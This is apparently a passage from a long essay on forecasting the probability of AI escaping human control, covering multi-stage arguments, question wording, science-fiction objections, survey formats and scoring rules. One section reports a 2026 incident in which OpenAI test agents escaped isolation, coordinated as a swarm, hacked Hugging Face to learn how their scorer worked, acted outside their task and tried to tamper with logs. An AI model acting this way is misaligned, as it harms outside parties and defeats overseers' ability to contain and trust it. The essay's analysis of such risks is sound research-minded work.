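Listing the ways an escape could happen, instead of telling a single story, can raise the probability a forecaster gives it. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Spelling out what a description includes, which they call unpacking, raises the probability. For example, people give a higher probability that someone died of "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than of "natural causes", though both phrases cover the same deaths.

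One explanation is that people take the list as a hint, assuming that an experimenter who mentions cancer must have a reason. Tversky and Koehler tested this by letting each person's phone number set the question. Someone whose number ended in 3, for example, had to say what percentage of couples have three children. A phone number contains no hint about families, but the percentages for the different digits still added up to more than 100.

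Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect and lowers the probability people give the scenario. A survey that names five routes to an AI disaster and groups everything else as "no disaster" will therefore tend to get higher probabilities of disaster than one that asks about "disaster" and names five ways for things to go well. In an invented example, someone might give 10 percent to "AI escapes human control". Asked separately about escape through hacking, bribed staff, a stolen copy, a gradual handover of decisions and any other route, they might give 4 percent to each, for a total of 20 percent.

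The experiments don't show which total this person should believe. The list may have reminded them of real dangers that the short description didn't mention, or it may have made each danger seem too likely. They now know that their 10 percent depended on the wording, and should treat their estimate as roughly 10 to 20 percent. Tversky and Koehler found that the effect is weaker when people judge frequencies rather than probabilities, which is another reason to count futures out of 100.

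### Multiplying the stages of an argument

A forecaster can also drop the stories and list the conditions that nearly all of them share. Carlsmith did this for the claim that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He split the claim into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The "powerful planning AI" in the first premise is AI that beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy, makes plans, and understands what it would gain by having power over people.

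| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning AI is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
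| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent and thought he should perhaps add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises. He acknowledged that low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1 to about 40 percent, and that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent, but the note doesn't give new figures for the premises.

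Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't estimate a scenario's probability by multiplying together the probabilities of its stages. The wiki entry *Multiple Stage Fallacy* sets out his case, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at 2 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied at most a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chances at 75 percent.

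The entry grants that 2 percent may have been a reasonable estimate in advance. Silver's mistake was more likely to assume that Trump, after winning four times against expectations, would still have no better than a 50 percent chance at the fifth stage. Yudkowsky argues more broadly that people are reluctant to give any stage a probability as high as 95 percent, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence, so anyone can make anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. He calls the approach "a doomed methodology". That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one primary election, which became famous because its outcome was unlikely.

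Soares applies the criticism to Carlsmith. If someone tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* stages, their answer will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six stages give about 1.5 percent and three give 12.5 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent is between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method. Soares gave the premises in a three-premise version of the argument probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. When he used all six premises, he got 69 percent. Splitting the same argument into more premises lowered his answer by 8 points, even though he was watching for this problem.

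Ten stages at 50 percent each give a scenario a probability of just under 1 in 1,000, which is negligible by the convention used here. Anyone who gets a negligible probability by multiplying should check whether it is still negligible after merging a few of the stages, because dividing a scenario into many stages can make it look absurd when it is merely unlikely.

Soares's main explanation is that stages tend to have causes in common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster can't tell whether the world is fragile or sturdy and gives each an even chance. Each of six stages on the way to disaster has a 90 percent chance of happening in a fragile world and a 10 percent chance in a sturdy one. Each stage then has an average chance of 50 percent, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6 percent. But the real chance of disaster is half of 0.9 to the power of six, plus a negligible contribution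 from the sturdy world, which is 27 percent, or 17 times the forecaster's figure. Multiplying works if the probability of each stage assumes that the earlier stages have happened. The forecaster's mistake was to keep using 50 percent after the first stage, because once that stage has happened the world is probably fragile, and the chance of the second stage is 82 percent.

Carlsmith agreed that common causes matter, and suggested very fast AI progress and general human incompetence as candidates. He was also considering a higher probability for his fifth premise, since a world in which AI has done a trillion dollars of damage may well be one in which it can do far worse. But he didn't think the method was at fault, because some claims do require several things to happen. His example is a prediction that next New Year's Day, shortly after you win the lottery, you will be struck by lightning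 while a shark is eating you. It would be silly to refuse to multiply the probabilities in that case. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe has at least two or three separate parts: someone has to build the AI, making it safe has to be hard, and people have to fail. How hard it is to make AI safe has no obvious connection with how soon it arrives.

Soares also applied the method to survival instead of catastrophe. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to sound uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent. That makes survival 22.5 percent likely and catastrophe 77.5 percent likely. (Soares says these aren't his own numbers.) Carlsmith answered that survival doesn't need all three. People might cope with less than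 20 years, for instance, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes a related complaint, that Carlsmith's premises are about avoiding a catastrophe rather than reaching a state where one is extremely unlikely, and that this may bias everyone's estimates downwards.

A list of alternative routes to disaster can be misused to inflate the total probability, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Eight independent routes at 5 percent each give a total of 34 percent. If the correct figure for each is 1 percent, the total is only 8 percent. Few people would object to 5 percent for any one route, because it sounds modest.

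Carlsmith makes the stronger case on whether to multiply the stages' probabilities, but Soares is more persuasive about how far to trust the product. A forecaster can follow Soares's suggestion and break both catastrophe and survival into stages. If one breakdown gives a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and the other gives 78 percent, the estimate depends mostly on the choice of breakdown, and the forecaster should look for stages that aren't required and for causes that the stages share. If both give something near 10 percent, the forecaster has reason to take the figure more seriously. Carlsmith got about 5 percent from each of the other versions of his argument he tried, but he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so the agreement is weak evidence.

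### A template for the question

If the question is vague, the assessment can go wrong before anyone estimates a probability. A usable question has five parts. The example below is for strict loss of control, meaning loss of control that is severe and hard to reverse.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | AI systems take power from nearly all of humanity, against people's wishes |
| Date | By the end of 2070 |
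| Conditions | None |
| What would count as it having happened | For a full year, the world's major governments have tried to shut the systems down or overrule them, and have failed; or no people are left to try |
| Details that can be dropped | Who built the systems, whether there is one or many, how they got out, which weapons they use, whether anyone dies |

The outcome needs careful wording because two people can agree about events and disagree about what to call them. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* describes a project in which superforecasters gave their own probabilities for his six premises. They put the chance of all six being true at 1 percent, compared with his original 5 percent. Part of the gap comes from the last premise, that a permanent loss of power to AI would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave this 95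 percent, and the superforecasters gave it 40 percent. The disagreement is at least partly about values, and the question in the table avoids it by covering only the loss of power.

The same superforecasters' estimates show how much the date and conditions matter. They gave a 1 percent chance that Carlsmith's premises would all be true by 2070. In a separate question, they gave a 6 percent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI exists by 2070, which they thought 40 percent likely. Multiplying the two gives a 2.4 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and the catastrophe follows by 2200. These three figures are consistent because they refer to different events and conditions, but any of them could be reported as "the risk from AI".

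Anyone who adds a condition to a scenario should also state the condition's probability. Adding "if someone builds superintelligence" to the example changes the question, and a listener who misses the "if" will mistake the answer for an unconditional forecast.

The fourth row is the hardest to write. People fear a permanent loss of power, but nobody can confirm by 2070 that a loss is permanent, so the example uses a year of failed attempts to reverse it. This would wrongly include an escape that people reverse after 18 months, and miss an AI that had persuaded governments not to try. Carlsmith admits that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market, and he warns that very precise versions can exclude scenarios that matter. A decent test is to invent three or four borderline cases and see whether two people who disagree about the risk would classify them the same way. If they would,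 the wording is good enough for a conversation, even if it is too imprecise for a prediction market.

The last row keeps the question about the class of scenarios rather than a single story. To fill it in, the forecaster removes one detail at a time from the story that prompted the question and asks whether the result would still count. Suppose the story has a Californian company losing control of its AI. If an escape from a laboratory in Shenzhen would count just as well, California belongs in the last row, and an argument that no Californian company would be so careless applies only to the original story.

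## How much "it sounds like science fiction" counts as evidence

Probably the most common objection to the idea of AI escaping human control is that it sounds like science fiction. That is evidence against the idea if false ideas about the future sound like fiction more often than true ones do. So people who take the scenario seriously aren't quite right when they reply, as they tend to, that how a claim sounds has nothing to do with whether it's true. The strength of the evidence, measured by the likelihood ratio, determines whether the objection can turn a middling probability into a negligible one.

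### How absurd predictions have fared

Yudkowsky accepts in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) that the absurdity heuristic is often right. Most objects fall when you let go of them, so anyone who finds a rising object absurd will rarely be wrong. But a helium balloon does rise, and a person who knows the physics can calculate how fast. Yudkowsky thinks that such a calculation, or good statistical evidence, should override the impression of absurdity. He adds that the heuristic doesn't work when surface patterns are changing, as he thinks they do over fifty years. In 1913, for example, Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for selling shares in a radio telephone company because he had said that people would soon send the human voice across the Atlantic.

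Yudkowsky goes further and claims that over the last few centuries the heuristic has done worse than spreading belief evenly over the possibilities ("maximum entropy"). He thinks people would have predicted the future better by saying "I don't know".

A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had looked only at absurd-sounding things that went on to happen. The commenter recalled a list of predictions made in 1900 about the coming century, of which maybe half had turned out right or nearly right. Neither of them has the evidence to settle whether sounding absurd makes a prediction less likely to come true. To test that, someone would have to sort old predictions by how absurd they sounded at the time and count the successes in each group. Yudkowsky describes only the successes in the absurd group, and the commenter's list mixes the two groups.

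The commenter later pointed out that "absurd" can mean either that a claim lacks surface plausibility or that its probability is tiny, say below 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He still thought that surface implausibility was some evidence against a claim, but he agreed that it can never by itself justify a tiny probability for something far in the future.

### When to dismiss a claim without studying it

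Nobody has time to investigate every strange claim. Scott Alexander discusses this problem in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. He had made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as long as Ireland, and a reader worried that he was relying on the absurdity heuristic even though he believes things many people find absurd, including AI risk.

Alexander answered that every argument depends on an absurdity judgement somewhere. If he calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he'd still be assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. If he checked that, he'd be assuming that they have no secret construction technology. In conversation, he thinks it's fine to stop once the listeners agree that something is absurd, but not when there are people on both sides. He remembers looking for rebuttals of a book about extrasensory perception and finding only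 mockery, which was no help to someone who wanted to know what was wrong with it.

For private thinking he offers what he calls parts of "a mediocre answer". One is to keep track of predictions. If things you call 1 percent likely happen a third of the time, you are dismissing claims too early. Another is to investigate something you're sure about every so often, in case you're wrong. He also suggests asking why you are considering the idea at all. A random number between one and a million could turn out to be 282,058, but you had no reason to think of that number, so you can dismiss it. Neom deserves some thought because a government is backing it, and anyone who calls it absurd should be able to explain why a government would waste $500 billion. (Alexander's explanation is a megalomaniac king whom people are afraid to contradict.)

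By that standard, someone who calls AI escape absurd needs to explain why Geoffrey Hinton and many other AI researchers disagree. One proposed explanation, that talk of AI risk attracts investment to AI companies, might account for what company executives say, but it's a poor explanation for what academics say. Alexander admits that he hates this kind of reasoning about motives and that it "always" fails, so it's weak evidence for either side.

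On the blog Practical Ethics, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg describes a broader habit that he calls the silliness heuristic. People dismiss a message as silly if it seems obviously false, but also if believing it would change nothing for them, if taking it seriously would make them look foolish, or if discussing it would cause trouble in their community. Only the first reason bears on whether the message is true. Someone who is embarrassed to bring up killer robots at work would be equally embarrassed whether or not the threat was real. An objection that comes from that embarrassment therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the probability.

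Newspapers covered a Cambridge project on existential risk with pictures of red-eyed robots and headlines about the Terminator. Sandberg, writing afterwards, argues that editors use these images because readers recognise them, even when the researchers have explained that the real threat is very different. Other newspapers then copy the coverage. So some of the resemblance between AI risk and science fiction comes from the people who illustrate the articles.

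One view is that dismissing claims because they sound like science fiction filters out a lot of nonsense, but suits a world where claims are about familiar things. If experts disagreed about whether an asteroid would hit the Earth, most people would want astronomers to find out. Few would fund a study of the risk from summoning demons. On this view, people who find machine intelligence silly treat it like the demons, usually without checking whether experts disagree about it, as they do in the asteroid example.

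### The best case for the objection

*A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, by the AI researcher David Krueger, gives eight rules of thumb that might reasonably lead machine-learning researchers to ignore the subject. By these rules, the case is suspect because the worried people are outsiders like Elon Musk, prophets of doom have been wrong about earlier technologies, nobody can say concretely how the disaster would happen, and the idea comes from Hollywood. The rules also count against the idea because no test could refute it, it's too extreme, it doesn't match researchers' experience of their own systems, which are "dumb as doorknobs", and the disaster is too far off to prepare for.

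Krueger wrote these objections from the point of view of someone barely familiar with the arguments, and he says that many of them reflect misunderstandings. One commenter, who identified as a senior safety researcher, complained that they were strawmen. The complaint is fair for the first one, since Krueger notes that a number of experts had voiced concern. The doorknob argument is also less convincing now than when he wrote it. But the poor record of earlier doomsayers and the difficulty of testing the claim are still decent reasons for doubt.

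*Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument* gives a better reason to doubt an idea that resembles fiction. Most bad ideas disappear before many people hear of them, but a bad idea that makes a good film can still reach a wide audience. The ideas a person has heard of from fiction will therefore be worse, on average, than the others they have heard of, even if novelists are no more attracted to false ideas than to true ones.

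In an invented example, 9 of 252 ideas about the future are true and 243 are false. Fiction includes one in nine of the true ideas and one in nine of the false ones. A listener hears of every true idea and every idea that appears in fiction, but of only a quarter of the remaining false ones.

| | True ideas | False ideas |
|---|---|---|
| In fiction, and the listener hears of them | 1 | 27 |
| Not in fiction, and the listener hears of them | 8 | 54 |
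| Not in fiction, and the listener never hears of them | 0 | 162 |

The listener has heard of 90 ideas, and 9 of them are true, so an idea they have heard of has a 10 percent chance of being true. But they know 28 ideas that appear in fiction, and only one of those is true, so an idea from that group has a 3.6 percent chance of being true.

Calculating with odds gives the same answer. Among the ideas the listener knows, one in nine of the true ones appears in fiction, compared with one in three of the false ones. The resemblance is three times as common among false ideas, so the likelihood ratio is one third. If a forecaster gave AI escape a 10 percent chance before considering how it sounds, this objection would lower the odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 27, or 3.6 percent. That would take the scenario out of the middling range, but 3.6 percent is still 36 times 1 in 1,000, the level below which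 a probability counts as negligible here.

The effect depends on how the listener came across the idea. Someone who learned about loss of control from a scientific review would probably have read about it there even if no film had ever used it, so the ratio goes back to 1. A commenter on the post added that the update should depend on science fiction's track record, which could raise or lower the probability. Engineers also build things they have read about, such as tablet computers, which worked out, and jetpacks, which mostly didn't.

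If several experts worry about AI because they read the same novels, their agreement counts for less. The artist and researcher Dejan Grba argues in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) that science fiction has inspired generations of scientists and engineers and can make an idea seem established whether or not it's valid. But he also describes science influencing fiction. By his account, the computer scientist John von Neumann considered and rejected the idea of runaway AI in the mid-1940s, and the wartime code-breaker Jack Good proposed a version of it about two decades later. A resemblance between a film and a research paper doesn't show which borrowed from the other.

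In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, Richard Hanania says he finds the arguments for AI doom somewhat compelling one at a time but has always suspected that they are wrong. His explanation is that a sceptic needs only one good counterargument. If there are ten, each with a 20 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. He lists eight counterarguments he finds plausible, including that extra intelligence brings quickly diminishing returns (25 percent), that making AI safe turns out to be fairly trivial (30 percent) and that AI research stalls indefinitely (35 percent). Multiplying the chances that each of the eight is wrong gives a 12 percent chance of doom.

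Hanania says he made up the numbers and that some of the eight possibilities overlap, which his calculation doesn't account for. One reader answered that the same method would prove the opposite, since there are also many ways AI could kill everyone and only one has to work. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) more carefully sets out the argument for catastrophe step by step and then looks for gaps in it.

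Even if Hanania's calculation is right, 12 percent is a middling probability. He expects arguments he hasn't thought of would lower it. He also estimates a 4 percent chance that AI is an existential risk people can do something about, and thinks that is high enough to justify working on the problem. His essay argues well against being nearly certain of doom, but it gives little reason to ignore the scenario.

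### What it would take to reach 1 in 100,000

Moving from 10 percent to 1 in 100,000 means dividing the odds by about 11,000. The selection argument divided them by 3.

No plausible figures for science fiction could close the gap. Suppose every false idea about the future resembled science fiction. The resemblance would then be 11,000 times as common among false ideas only if just one true development in 11,000 shared it. The real share is higher. Video calls, for example, appeared in science fiction before they existed.

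Adding Krueger's other rules of thumb doesn't get there either. If all eight were independent and each were worth a factor of 3, their combined factor would be 3⁸, or 6,561, which would take 10 percent to about 1 in 59,000. But they aren't independent, because an idea that seems too extreme will usually also sound like Hollywood and fall outside a researcher's experience. If the eight amount to three independent objections, the factor is 27 and the probability is 0.4 percent. By Hanania's method, starting from certainty of doom, it would take 52 independent counterarguments to get there, each with a 20 percent chance of being right.

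The person who wrote up the "ridiculous" argument called it "extremely strong" and thought it was the only way people arrive at a very low probability of AI doom. But in the comments, the same person put the risk at about 60 percent, down from the roughly 99 percent that Yudkowsky's model would imply, which lowers the odds by a factor of 66.

A tiny probability is easy to justify when strong independent evidence supports it. Yudkowsky points out that none of the 20th century's "absurd" events broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. A commenter noted that nuclear reactions did break the 1850 version of the law, which did not count mass as a form of energy. A scenario that needs a perpetual-motion machine can safely be assigned a probability far below 1 in 100,000.

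Nobody has shown that AI escape breaks a law of physics, but two good arguments could together justify giving it a very low probability. Suppose a sceptic is 99 percent sure that AI will level off well below the ability it would need to escape, and also 99 percent sure that operators will always be able to shut down any system, however able it is. If the two arguments fail independently, and the chance of escape is 10 percent when both fail, the overall chance is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000. Someone with that much confidence in both arguments can defend that number, but only with evidence about AI and shutdown procedures, not by pointing to how the scenario sounds.

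History also provides some evidence, but less than it seems to. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* says that estimates should start from zero because humans have never gone extinct. But zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero, so no discovery could change the mind of a forecaster who started from a literal zero. The essay accepts that the past is limited evidence. Anyone alive to check the record will also always find that humanity has survived so far. The "ridiculous" post instead cites 12,000 years of growth in the value of what people consume, but its author admits that the fitted curve has no values from 2047 onwards.

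### When people use fiction as evidence for a scenario

People also make the opposite mistake of treating a story as a reason to believe a scenario. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, another essay from 2007, Yudkowsky describes suggesting that someone might build a very smart AI and being asked, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" The person is treating the film as a historical case, as though it had happened in some other country, rather than as a prophecy.

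Yudkowsky caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone had cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much smarter. He replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised he was arguing about a fictional character.

Novelists have to pick one course of events and fill in the details where a forecaster could say "I don't know", so even a carefully researched novel contains no probabilities. Anyone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked one very specific future out of an enormous number, with no evidence for it. That choice also shapes their later questions, such as who would win the war between humans and robots.

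Stories are biased toward entertaining scenarios. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. That might be more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots. So films can make people too relaxed about AI as easily as too frightened, and a forecaster should ignore them in both cases, apart from the small adjustment for how the idea became famous.

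### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone telling them to. A year earlier, many people would have said this sounded like science fiction.

In August, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which reports that the agents were taking an internal test of hacking skills, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own, and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that its customers' data was not affected.

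Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigated separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. They had already found a way to produce the answers but believed that an automated scorer would check how they got them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

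The three researchers who investigated spent only six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how far the break-in went. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they disclosed any important cuts. They also used one of OpenAI's models to help read the transcripts and, according to Platformer, couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

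Even so, the two reports document several elements of old AI stories. AI agents left a confined environment, found each other, divided up the work and sometimes called themselves a "swarm". Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. Many joined the attack although, according to Wijk and colleagues, they realised it was unethical and outside their task. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. Anyone who gave these events a negligible probability because they sounded like fiction was badly wrong, and should now be slower to use that argument about what might come next.

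In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), Alexander remembers sceptics saying that AI would be dangerous only if someone could "magically" get billions of dollars of computing power and "magically" make the systems a thousand times larger. Companies then did both by ordinary means.

The incident doesn't show that AI will take over or that humanity will go extinct. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Nothing in the reports shows them trying to gain lasting power over people. OpenAI stopped them and locked away the model mainly responsible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe, though the outside researchers didn't test this claim.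 A takeover would require AI systems to keep going while capable people were trying to stop them, whereas these agents went unnoticed for days and were then stopped.

An incident like this is also fairly likely in a world where people stay in control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 60 percent chance of seeing one by now if AI is eventually going to escape for good, and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so someone who put the chance of permanent escape at 10 percent before the incident should now put it at about 18 percent, and someone who put it at 1 in 100,000 should now put it at 1 in 50,000.

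Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, has written that the incident feels more than 50 percent of the way to a full AI takeover. She is describing how far the agents got, not the probability of a takeover, which could still be low.

Others found the incident reassuring. Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for concluding, as Alexander reads him, that AI going rogue is less bad than people feared because the first case did little damage. Alexander compares this to feeling the light rain at the edge of a hurricane and deciding that it will be mild. He's right that a mild first case is weak evidence, because if AI systems improve gradually, the first one to go rogue will probably do limited damage whether or not later ones do worse. But people know that hurricanes get stronger towards the centre because they have measured many of them, and nobody has a record like that for AI.

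## Putting a number on the scenario

Once forecasters have worded the question carefully, it makes sense for them to estimate the rough size of the probability before refining it. They mainly need to avoid being wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, since small errors hardly matter. The example here is again whether AI systems will take power from nearly all of humanity by the end of 2070.

### From an order of magnitude to a number

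The forecaster starts by choosing an order of magnitude: 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on down to 1 in 10 million. Choosing between 8 and 12 percent is pointless before deciding whether the answer is closer to 10 percent or 0.1 percent.

The next step is to compare that choice with events whose frequency people know.

| Probability | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | A fair die lands on five |
| 1 in 8 | A fair coin lands heads three times in a row |
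| About 1 in 100 | An American dies in a car accident at some point in their life |
| 1 in 1,024 | A fair coin lands heads ten times in a row |
| About 1 in 300,000 | A person dies from lightning at some point in their life |
| About 1 in 10 million | A random newborn becomes US president |

These events give the forecaster a feel for how large each probability is, but they aren't evidence about AI. Someone who chose 1 in 1,000 is claiming that an AI takeover is about as likely as flipping ten heads in a row. If that seems wrong, they should move up or down the table.

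Then the forecaster restates the number in other forms. Ten percent is 9 to 1 against, 10 futures out of 100, or a 90 percent chance that it won't happen. Someone who says "1 percent" but means "basically never" may find "one future in every hundred" too high. If so, their real estimate is below 1 percent.

The earlier urn bet can narrow the range further. The urn now holds 1,000 balls, and they choose between betting on the takeover and betting on drawing a red ball. If one ball is red, they'd rather bet on the takeover, so their probability for it is above 0.1 percent. If 300 are red, they'd rather bet on the urn, so it is below 30 percent. They choose the takeover at 50 red balls and the urn at 150. At 100 they can't decide, so their probability is about 10 percent.

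Bets with real stakes work less well. Someone who puts the takeover at 1 in 1,000 should be willing to risk $100 to win $1 by betting that it won't happen, because they would gain about 90 cents on average. If they refuse, they may think the takeover is likelier than they said, or they may just not want to tie up $100 until 2070 to win $1. The urn avoids this problem because both options pay the same prize at the same time.

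The number is only now worth refining, by breaking both the scenario and survival into stages and looking at other people's answers. It's fair to ask whether refining such a shaky estimate achieves anything. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested a similar complaint in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. Their subject was foreign policy, where many analysts say that numerical probabilities add arbitrary detail. They rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to the coarser categories that common phrases express, including phrases that intelligence analysts currently have to use. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

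The loss from rounding is larger when the rounding is coarser and when the forecaster is more skilled, as in Mellers's rounding test. A test that finds no significant loss from mild rounding doesn't prove that the extra digits carried no information, since the loss may be too small for the test to detect. Friedman and colleagues conclude that foreign policy debates would be more informative if people added numbers to their verbal descriptions of uncertainty.

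Their forecasters answered questions that were resolved soon enough to score. Nobody has scored a forecast for 2070, so there is little basis for claiming that anyone can tell 10 percent from 11 percent on this question, though it seems reasonable to aim to tell 3 percent from 10 percent.

### The same people, asked in percentages and in odds

How a survey asks for a small probability can matter more than who answers it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2 percent. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, it showed people the probabilities of ten events, including death by lightning and a newborn becoming president, then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, and from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million for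 extinction from any cause.

The change in survey format lowered the median estimate for AI extinction by a factor of 600,000. That is 60 times as large as the factor of 10,000 between the speaker who puts AI escape at 10 percent and the one who puts it at 1 in 100,000. Extinction from AI went from being 6,000 times as likely as a given person dying from lightning to a third as likely as a given newborn becoming president.

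One explanation is that people hold a vague view, such as "possible but extremely unlikely", and turn it into whatever number sounds extreme in the format they're given. They think of percentages as running from 1 to 99, so they write 1 or 2. They mostly see odds used for lotteries and freak accidents, where 1 in 50 sounds high, so they write odds of one in millions. If that's right, neither median is good evidence of what these people believe.

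The experiment changed two things, though. The odds version also came with a list of mostly unfamiliar probabilities, some of them tiny, and those examples alone could have lowered the answers. To separate the two effects, someone would have to show one group rare events written as percentages and another group common events written as odds. The examples in the comparison table above could also lower readers' estimates, so the table includes a die and a coin as well as lightning.

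It's also unclear how far the effect extends to experts. The question came up in the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, but nobody in the exchange had the data to settle it. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, guessed that the effect was weaker among the experts and superforecasters in its tournament, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that a weaker effect could still be enormous. If the format shifted experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their median, which people quote as a reason to take AI risk seriously, would go from 3 percent to 0.003 percent.

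People give yet another answer when the scale uses words instead of numbers. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* describes two surveys of Americans. In the first, an estimated 66 percent of the population thought extinction from AI was "not at all likely". The second asked for a percentage chance by 2100, and the median answer was 15 percent and the mean 26 percent. Unless opinion moved a lot between the surveys, at least one American in six would choose "not at all likely" in the first and 15 percent or more in the second.

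Asking people to estimate a very small probability may distort their estimate. According to the institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. The institute calls this the "Heisenberg effect" of forecasting. A forecaster who has spent a week thinking about AI escape should consider whether doing so has inflated their estimate.

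A forecaster can address this by answering in both formats, ideally on different days. If the two answers are within a factor of ten, the forecaster can settle on a number between them. If one is 2 percent and the other is 1 in 30 million, the forecaster doesn't have a probability yet, and saying so would be more honest than reporting whichever answer is in the format the form requires.

### Why the error goes unpunished

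In most fields, people who give bad probabilities eventually find out. Forecasting tournaments speed this up with scoring rules, which assign each forecast a penalty based on the outcome. The two most popular rules differ greatly in how they penalize errors about unlikely events.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance of happening. Someone who answers 10 percent scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, if it happens, and 0.1², or 0.01, if it doesn't. Their expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.090. Someone who answers 0.1 percent has an expected score of 0.0998, which is only slightly worse, even though their answer is a hundred times too small.

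Under the log score, a forecaster's penalty is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, without the minus sign. The person who answered 10 percent receives a penalty of 2.303 if the event happens and 0.105 if it doesn't, for an expected penalty of 0.325. The person who answered 0.1 percent is penalized 6.908 if it happens and 0.001 if it doesn't, for an expected penalty of 0.692. Anyone who answers zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens.

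| Answer for an event with a true chance of 10% | Expected Brier score | Expected log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0900 | 0.325 |
| 20% | 0.1000 | 0.362 |
| 0.1% | 0.0998 | 0.692 |

The Brier score and the log score are both "strictly proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. But the Brier score rates an answer that is a hundred times too low as slightly better than one that is double the right value. Under the log score, the low answer's extra penalty over the right answer is about ten times the high answer's.

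In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers scored forecasts of world events with a wide family of rules and found that the conclusions varied greatly depending on the rule. They note that researchers often find little difference between rules, but usually compare only a few popular ones. So a forecaster's good Brier score is weak evidence that their very low probabilities are right, and the log score is a better test of those.

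Even the log score penalises a dismissive answer only when the event happens. Nine times out of ten it won't, and the person who answered 0.1 percent will then have the better score under both rules. Over ten independent events of this kind, there is a 35 percent chance that none happens and the person who was wrong by a factor of a hundred gets the better total score. Human extinction poses a further problem, because the only outcome that would count against the dismissive forecaster would leave no one to score the forecasts.

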